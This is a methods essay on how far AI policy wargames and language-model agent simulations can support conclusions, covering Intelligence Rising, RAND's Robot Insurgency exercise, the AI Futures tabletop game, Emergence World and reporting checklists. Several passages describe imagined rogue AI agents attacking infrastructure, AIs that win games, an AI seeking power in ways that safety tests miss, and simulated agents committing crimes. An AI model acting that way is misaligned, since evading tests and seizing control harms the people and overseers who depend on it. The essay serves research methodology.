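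The missing forms leave room for large errors. Suppose the losing side attacked in 12 of the 17 documented games (the 12 is invented). The share across all 43 games would be 28 per cent if it attacked in none of the other 26, and 88 per cent if it attacked in all of them. The paper gives most of its frequencies in words, which can change when the findings are summarised. Its table of recurring events has the losing side attacking "in quite a few games", with a cyber operation as the example. In the preprint's summary, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that races "often" lead the loser to use military action.

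The paper divides the 38 games held outside conferences into 22 paid workshops and 17 free ones, which add up to 39. The appendix shows that one of the 22 paid games took place at a conference in March 2023, so the correct figures are 21 and 17. The mistake doesn't affect the findings, but readers can find it only because the paper lists every game. A similar list with a coded outcome for each game would have let readers check the findings too.

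The players were unrepresentative of the people who would handle an AI crisis. The 38 groups that played outside conferences included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies, but the paper lists none as a government body. The other five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the games more realistic, but it also means many players may have arrived with the same picture of an AI race. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which the facilitators admit could reflect the players' own views.

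### Assumptions that return as findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems for governments unless governments acted early, and they report that governments fell behind in most games. This result has some value because the players could have acted early and mostly chose not to, but it can't show that real governments will keep falling behind. The paper's historical examples, the slow regulation of cars and social media, are better evidence for that.

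The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts. They wanted players to consider that progress might be faster than expected, and a short timeline kept the geopolitical situation familiar. Governments in the game therefore had less time to respond than the designers thought likely in reality. Actual progress was later closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected, but they had chosen that pace for teaching and not as a forecast, so this is no evidence that such games predict well.

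Several other findings also resemble the rules:

| Finding | What the game already contained |
|---|---|
| Players try to accumulate power and resources | Soft, military and cyber power all count towards winning |
| Blocs form along national lines | The teams are two rival governments and companies from their countries |
| China can nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States | The facilitator makes the American team pass extra checks, for example for opposition in Congress |
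| Agreements need rigorous verification | The more effort players put into verification, the harder the facilitator makes it to defect |

When each country has one government team and one company team, the four teams can be split into two pairs in three ways, so random pairing would produce national blocs in a third of games. Players formed them much more often than that, and the Chinese government and company teams often sat together without being told to. This shows something about how players understood their roles, but it is weaker evidence about real companies, which have foreign investors and customers to consider.

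The designers could have tested their assumptions by varying them, for example by running half the games with slower AI progress and checking whether governments still fell behind. With 21 games in one group and 22 in the other, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points for an outcome that occurs half the time. They could have detected only a very large effect, but that would have been enough to show whether the pace of AI progress caused most of the result.

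The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the rules, because the facilitator directly offered them the option to delay. But teams had victory conditions to meet and often reached radically transformative AI in the final turn, so a team that delayed would have had no later turn in which to benefit. The designers could test whether this affected the players' decisions by letting some games continue for two more turns.

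### Changed views and policy advice

The facilitators also say that running the game made them more worried that an AI race could lead directly to war. They became more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. One reason was that players in the role of the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, so the technology itself often posed less risk in games that China won.

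Those players came mostly from the United States and Europe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that many were more comfortable playing Western actors, and they doubt that confident portrayals are necessarily accurate. They also attribute much of China's success at developing safe AI in the game to its ability to nationalise companies, which the facilitators' rulings partly made easier. The games therefore show how a mainly Western group imagines the Chinese government. A conclusion about the real one would need evidence from Chinese policy and from people who know it well.

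The paper's recommendations differ in how much they depend on the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments consider nationalising AI companies early and prepare the legal means to do so. They add that this will be harder in the United States, and the facilitators also assumed this in their rulings. They recommend binding international agreements with technical verification, and want governments to assess whether strict regulation might be necessary even before there is scientific consensus about harm. Their advice that decision-makers should expect rapid change has support from outside the game, since both experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests.

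Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They write that the three facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, and are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Small companies also had little part in the game's main story, although start-ups went on to produce some of the leading AI systems. They would like teams in other parts of the world to develop their own games so that the lessons can be compared.

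The designers justify the exercise mainly as a teaching tool. Players experience how other actors' goals can defeat their plans, and they can discuss dramatic changes that might sound too speculative in an ordinary meeting. The designers chose fast AI progress partly to change players' minds, and the facilitators had the impression that some players changed their beliefs considerably. A separate study is using surveys and interviews to check. If it confirms this, it will show that the game was persuasive, but not that it made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

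### RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants play senior American officials who advise the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

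The report's first main conclusion is that attribution of the attack "emerged as a key analytical need". The scenario made this very likely, because it withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. The incompatibility of the players' preferred responses is more informative. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. An official who guessed wrong in the first week could make the right response impossible in the second, and this problem would exist whether it came up in one game or in all four.

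The researchers made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. The players also differed. In the third exercise, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. These differences make a concern more notable if it came up in every exercise. But if the officials had reached a different decision from the analysts, it would have been impossible to tell whether their experience or the revised scenario was the reason.

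Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and won't judge which policies are best until a scenario has been run enough times. More runs would give a better estimate of which policies players prefer, but not of whether those policies would stop a cyberattack. Their plan for future exercises is more promising. They may let some players identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether players use this ability and whether it changes their decisions. Comparing their decisions with those of other players could show that attribution matters less than the first players thought.

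### Crediting one changed condition

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs its own tabletop exercise. According to someone who played in two of these games, the first had an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI. That government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having less computing power and international influence, which left it with nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't care about the risk of an AI takeover.

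The explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it. Even if it makes no difference which government is competent, a pair of games could come out this way up to a quarter of the time, with the maximum reached if humans win half of all games. Other things mattered too. A participant thought that China could have bargained more aggressively in the second game. The AIs' goals in that game were also drawn at random, and the draw alone might have decided who won, since it could have produced harmless goals.

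Repeating each version a few times would help a lot. Suppose humans won all four games with a competent American government and none of four with a competent Chinese one. If the version made no difference, all four wins would fall in the same version in only 2 of 70 possible arrangements, or about 3 per cent of the time. The organisers would also have to mix the players between versions and use the same set of AI goals in both. Otherwise, differences in the players or the AI goals could explain the result.

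The same problem affects a much more elaborate simulation with language models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five virtual towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had to earn energy to survive, and proposals to change a town's rules needed 70 per cent approval.

All ten agents survived in the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no recorded crimes. Gemini 3 Flash's agents committed 683 crimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast's committed 183 before their town died out after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed two, but they neglected their own survival and were all dead within a week. The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presented these results as a comparison of the models' safety.

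Total crimes are a poor measure for such a comparison because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's and Grok's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's did so for 15 days and Grok's for four, so a ranking by total crimes makes Gemini look almost four times as bad as Grok. It also makes GPT-5-mini look safe, although its agents had less time to commit crimes and failed at the most basic task.

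Each town is also only one observation, however many crimes its agents commit. Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, says that the company ran each configuration several times and took the published figures from "one representative run", and that the numbers varied but the general behaviour of each town was consistent. This is better than a single run, but the post gives neither the number of runs nor the range of results, so a reader can't tell how much two towns with the same model might differ. Angelo's article mentions only five simulations and leaves out the repeats.

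Emergence AI's boldest suggestion is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. In the mixed town, Claude agents committed crimes that they had not committed when they lived only with each other. However, they may have been defending themselves against their different neighbours or competing with them for energy. The researchers could separate these explanations by letting Claude agents see crimes that don't threaten them or their resources. If the agents stay peaceful, learning from peers is a less likely explanation.

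Emergence AI states that it makes no causal claims about the models. But in the same post it suggests that agents optimised for creativity may be "structurally predisposed to behavioral instability", mainly because the Gemini town was both the most inventive and the most violent. Nobody can tell from one town whether creativity had anything to do with the violence. Emergence AI also concludes that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures, which are designs with mathematical proofs that certain rules always hold. That may be right, but the simulation didn't test any such design.

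### Vivid stories and real probabilities

In about a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising, China invaded Taiwan mainly because of its computer chips. At best, one in three is the chance of such an invasion in worlds that begin like the game, not its overall chance in the real world. Suppose the game is perfectly realistic, but the world has only a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching the game's starting situation. The probability of an invasion by that route would then be 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3 per cent. The game would still provide no evidence about invasions that start in other ways.

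In the extreme case, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents appeared in every run because the scenario required them, and nobody would conclude that they are certain to appear in reality. It is easier to mistake an event's frequency in a game for its real probability when players choose the event themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in their games, and they call it "one of the most likely catalysts" of war late in an AI race. But the game made cyber power a resource and a way to win, and dice helped decide whether a theft succeeded. Estimating the real risk would require evidence about the security of AI companies and how governments have responded to past thefts.

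Memory can distort the frequencies further. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games of Intelligence Rising. Suppose they did so in 4 of the 43 games, and a facilitator remembers all four but only a third of the other 39. The facilitator would then remember nuclear weapons being used in 4 of 17 games, or 24 per cent, although the true share was 9 per cent. Recording each game's outcome the same day would prevent this mistake and take only a few minutes.

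*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows down. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, trend extrapolations, feedback from more than 100 people, and experience at OpenAI. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Exercises can help by suggesting moves that a writer working alone would miss, but 25 of them can't show how likely each move is. The forecasts up to 2026 rely heavily on extrapolating trends, which readers can check without running an exercise.

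Kokotajlo and his co-authors also point to a scenario that one of them wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That record is a reason to take his judgement seriously, but it doesn't show that the exercises improved the forecast. If players started a new game from the scenario's assumptions and arrived at one of its endings, that wouldn't count as independent confirmation.

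A detailed story often seems more likely than it is, because each detail makes it easier to imagine. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. *AI 2027* describes itself as one of many possible futures. In November 2025, its writers added a note to clarify the date in the title. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

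### What a few games can establish

A single game can support some useful conclusions. If a planner believes that a treaty could never lead to an attack, one believable game in which it does is enough to challenge that belief. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side sometimes attacked because it saw the leading side's AI as a threat to its existence. This shows that informed people can decide to attack through steps that make sense to them. Someone with government experience should then check each step, because an event that the rules allow may be impossible in a real ministry.

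A single game can also reveal a weakness in a plan. Players in all four Robot Insurgency exercises wanted to respond to the rogue AI by coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed. The plan has this weakness however many groups notice it, and engineers can investigate it without another game. In the AI Futures game that the AIs won, the companies' safety tests checked mainly for blatant misbehaviour and missed an AI that sought power in subtler ways. Developers can check whether their real tests have the same gap.

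Players may also discover that they lack an option. The RAND players wanted to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down everything, but doubted that the American government could. They also wanted a back channel to China to be already in place for discussing a rogue AI. A few games can't show that either measure would work, but they give officials a reason to find out before a crisis what is available.

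In the invented inspection study, one run in which a state evades the cap by renting computing power in a third country would be worth reporting, even if it were the only such run in 2,000. A lawyer could read the treaty and confirm that its cap doesn't cover rented computers. The number of runs would matter only if the researchers wanted to claim that states usually cheat this way.

A few games that reveal no problem are much less informative. If each group of players has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing a weakness, four groups will all miss it 81 per cent of the time. Inviting people with different expertise can improve those odds more than inviting more groups like the first ones, since a telecommunications engineer may see a weakness that twenty groups of diplomats would overlook.

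## Reporting the sample size, the variations and the claim

A program that runs a policy game can save every prompt, reply and ruling, whereas the facilitators of Intelligence Rising relied on memory for most of their games. But readers still depend on the researchers to explain how many cases the study really has, what else they tried and how far the result extends. A report that omits this information can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate.

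### Sample size by level

The invented inspection study has several sample sizes:

| Level | Number in the main comparison |
|---|---|
| Language models | 1 |
| Scenarios | 20 |
| Wordings of the briefing | 1 |
| Runs of each scenario | 50 with inspections, 50 without |
| Runs in total | 2,000 |
| Players in each run | 4 |
| Turns in each run | 8 |
| Decisions, at one per player per turn | 64,000 |

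The report should give all of these and state the level at which the researchers calculated the uncertainty. Here they calculated the interval of −2 to 22 points from the difference that inspections made in each of the 20 scenarios, rather than from individual runs, because runs of the same scenario resemble each other. The table also shows that the study used only one model and one wording, so it can't estimate how much the result would change with others.

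Published studies often omit the number of runs. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 simulations with language-model agents and asked whether someone could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked files. In 37 per cent of the papers they scored on reporting the number of runs, a reader could not tell what it was.

### Variations, exclusions and stopping

The report should give the range of every factor, how the researchers drew its values, and the weight of each scenario in the average. It should also give each scenario's result, so that readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own average. Suppose that inspections raised survival by an average of 17 points in the 13 scenarios where inspectors had more than a 0.3 chance per turn of finding a hidden data centre, and lowered it by an average of 3 points in the other seven. The overall average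 is (13 × 17 − 7 × 3) ÷ 20, or 10 points. A negotiator who doubts that real inspectors could reach 0.3 would see no sign of a benefit in the seven scenarios. But the margin of error on seven scenarios would be about 20 points either way, which is too wide to show that weak inspections don't help.

Studies with several models should report results separately for each model. In Touchent's nuclear study, an average across models would have hidden how much Claude Sonnet's advice depended on the language of the prompt.

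Readers also need a list of every condition the researchers tried, including those they dropped. If the researchers tested six kinds of inspectorate in the pilot and used only the most successful one in the full study, the new runs would give a fair estimate for that inspectorate, but not for inspections in general. Readers need the same information about prompts. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM. Under version 1.1, researchers who refined their prompts during a study should report whether they planned the changes in advance or made them after seeing interim results. Readers can check this more easily if the researchers registered their plan.

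Runs that end without an outcome can change the result, so the report should count them separately for each arm. Suppose that software faults stopped 40 of the 1,000 runs with inspections and 10 of the 1,000 without, and that the agreement survived in 60 per cent of the completed runs with inspections and 50 per cent of those without. If the agreement would have failed in all 40 stopped runs with inspections and survived in all 10 without, the difference over all runs would be 7.1 points. In the opposite case it would be 12.1. Unequal numbers of stopped runs may also mean that the faults are connected to the inspections, for example because inspection reports made the prompts too long for the model.

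The researchers should explain why they stopped running simulations when they did. Suppose inspections have no effect, but the researchers test the results after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Their risk of wrongly finding an effect is then about 14 per cent instead of 5. Readers can't tell from the final number of runs whether the researchers did this.

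### Models, prompts and the referee

Researchers should report the exact version of the model, how they accessed it, and the dates of the first and last runs. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with dated versions, and that the same model may behave differently on a website than through the interface for programmers. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, also recommends documenting the training cut-off, which helps readers judge whether the model could have read about the events in a scenario.

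Sampling settings such as the temperature belong in the report too, although reporting them doesn't guarantee that someone else will get the same replies. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that output can vary even at temperature zero, and that some newer models don't let users set the temperature.

The report needs to include the full prompts because a summary can omit the detail that produced the result. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues that presented the same information about a character as prose, a bullet list or a table. With one model, cooperation rates differed by 76 percentage points between formats, though with another the difference was only about one point. Two papers could therefore both state that players had personas and reach opposite conclusions about cooperation.

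Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose one of two letters and earn points for matching. The original prompt asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player will do. With that prompt, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the researchers addressed the model as a player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast. Someone who missed one phrase in the original paper could easily make this change by accident. With each of six other changes, such as a different format for the agents' memory, 30 to 55 per cent of runs settled on M, which is too close to the first result to distinguish with 20 runs. The researchers used a different model from the original study, so their test shows how sensitive their own version is and doesn't refute the original finding.

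Readers who have the prompts still need to know how the program turns replies into actions. If a model refuses to play a government that hides a data centre, and the program records any unreadable reply as "take no action", the refusals will look like compliance with the treaty. Of the papers that Downes and colleagues scored on this point, 85 per cent did not make clear whether the program asked again after an unusable reply, and 93 per cent gave no failure rate. Changing the rule for handling unreadable replies made no difference in the letter game, where they were fewer than 1 per cent of the total, but it could matter a great deal in a game with many refusals.

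The referee's rules are part of the experiment, so the report should include them in full. For the inspection study, that means the program and all its numbers. If a language model referees or codes outcomes, the report should list its version, settings and prompts in a separate entry. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a completed GUIDE-LLM checklist that separates the models that played conversation partners from the model that coached participants.

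If people code the outcomes, the report should give the number of coders, how they chose the records, whether they knew which condition each record came from, and their agreement corrected for chance. In the inspection study, a program does the coding, so readers need its exact rule and the results under slightly different rules.

Transcripts let readers check whether the coded outcome matches what happened. GUIDE-LLM lists them as optional because too few of the experts who voted on the checklist wanted to require them. The case for publishing them is stronger in policy games, because a single yes or no summarises eight turns of messages and decisions. Few people will read 2,000 transcripts, so researchers could publish all of them and highlight 20 chosen at random. If the researchers choose the examples themselves, readers can't tell how typical those are, which was also a problem with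 Emergence AI's "representative run".

### What existing standards cover

ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") is the most widely adopted format for describing agent-based models, according to *VISA* (2026), which proposes a more structured alternative. ODD's latest update, which *VISA* dates to 2020, is *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* by Grimm, Railsback and colleagues. It organises a description into seven elements, from the model's purpose to its detailed rules, and advises researchers to describe "what the program does, not what you think the model does".

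The 2020 version also has a place for the real-world patterns that researchers use to judge a model. Grimm and colleagues want researchers to include any pattern the researchers considered essential beforehand but the model failed to reproduce. The inspection researchers should therefore report it if they expected trusting states to cheat less and the simulated ones did not.

ODD covers the model but not the experiments, so a complete ODD description can leave out the number of runs. Grimm and colleagues considered adding a protocol for experiments, decided that it needed separate treatment, and provided a template in a supplement. ODD also predates simulations with language models, so it has no place for prompts or for how replies are converted into actions.

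The STRESS guidelines fill some of the gap on experiments. *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* (Monks, Currie and colleagues, 2018) provides three 20-item checklists, including one for agent-based models. Researchers who follow STRESS report how scenarios differ, the input values, the length and number of runs, and the method of random sampling. They must state whether others can get the code, but they don't have to share it. The EQUATOR Network, which maintains a database of reporting guidelines, gives the 2018 paper as the reference for STRESS.

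STRESS is meant to make results reproducible. Monks and colleagues recommend reporting how researchers validated a model, but don't require it, so the inspection study could satisfy all 20 items without any evidence about human players. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) found that the studies it examined met 74 per cent of the applicable STRESS items on average, but that adherence did not lead to reproducible results.

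Guidance for research with language models is newer and varies by field. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (2025) has 19 main items for health care. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations. GUIDE-LLM, published in July 2026, is closer to policy games because it covers behavioural and social science. Its 14 core items include the model version, the prompts, the settings, human checks of the output and competing interests. A panel of 80 experts voted on the items, and an item needed more than two-thirds support to become core. Comparison with other models and the risk that a model had seen the test material fell short, so they are optional. GUIDE-LLM includes the number of runs among the model settings, but it has no item on the level at which researchers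 calculate uncertainty.

*ODD+LLM* is the closest fit. It adds five blocks to ODD, covering how the agents process information, their identities, the model settings, each type of call to a model, and validation. The validation block includes the number of runs, the unit for calculating variance, and any comparison with people. Downes and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their format helps others rebuild a simulation. Their review, in which one person did all the scoring, found no paper that fully specified its main call to a model. Papers with policy conclusions specified it less fully than papers that explained a mechanism, but they also tended to use more complex systems.

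The inspection researchers could use *ODD+LLM* to describe the game, STRESS for the experiments, and GUIDE-LLM for the remaining model details. They would still have to add the scenario weights, every condition they tried, the stopping rule, and access to the transcripts.

### The inspection study, reported twice

The poor version of the invented report is short:

> In 2,000 simulations of an international AI treaty, agreements were 20 per cent more likely to survive when there were inspectors (p < 0.001). This proves that inspections work.

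The good version uses the same data:

> One language model played two states and two AI companies in 20 scenarios, 50 times each with inspections and 50 times each without. After eight turns, the agreement was in force in 60 per cent of runs with inspections and 50 per cent without, a difference of 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference is about 6 to 14 points for these 20 scenarios alone and about −2 to 22 points for scenarios across the tested ranges, so the study does not establish an average benefit beyond the 20. The difference ranged from −31 points in one scenario to 52 in another. The appendix gives the model version, dates, prompts, ranges and all excluded runs. No people have played this game, and the results are not an estimate of what governments would do.

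The good version replaces "2,000 simulations" with the numbers of models, scenarios and runs, because the total alone makes the evidence look much broader than it is. It also gives intervals instead of the p-value, which was calculated as if all 2,000 runs were independent.

"20 per cent more likely" is correct, because 60 is 20 per cent more than 50, but many readers would take it to mean 20 percentage points. Giving both survival rates prevents this misreading. The good version also replaces "work" with survival, the outcome the program recorded. Under the coding rule, an agreement can be in force while a state is hiding a data centre, so survival doesn't show that inspections stopped cheating.

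The good version also states which scenarios each interval covers. Although the narrower interval belongs to the registered result, the wider one comes first because most readers will want to apply the result to situations outside the list. The sentence about governments is necessary because the players have names such as "state" and "company", and readers may forget that one model plays them all.

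A news story could summarize this as "In a game played entirely by one AI model, a treaty survived somewhat more often with inspectors, but the benefit may not extend to other scenarios."

### Questions for a reader or journalist

- What exactly did the researchers count, and who or what decided each case?
- How many scenarios and models did they use, apart from the number of runs?
- Does the interval cover only those scenarios, or others as well?
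- In which scenarios, or with which models, did the result disappear or reverse?
- What else did the researchers try, and which runs did they leave out?
- Does the result hold with different wording, rules or referees?
- Have people played the same game, and did they respond in the same way?
- Who paid for the study, and can outsiders read the transcripts?

The first question alone would have helped readers of the conflicting reports on Payne's nuclear games.

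The wording of a claim should make clear what the evidence is about. "States cheated less" sounds like a finding about governments, whereas "the model cheated less when it played a state" does not. For the inspection study, suitable wording would be:

| Subject of the claim | Wording that the study supports | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation | "Under these rules, satellites alone expose a data centre hidden for eight turns about one time in three." | Evidence that real satellites do about as well |
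| The model | "In these 20 scenarios, this version of the model kept the agreement more often with inspections." | More scenarios, wordings and models |
| People | "Nobody has tested whether people would respond to inspections in the same way." | Human games with and without inspections |
| The world | "The study gives a reason to ask how reliably inspectors could find a hidden data centre." | Records of comparable agreements and predictions that proved correct |
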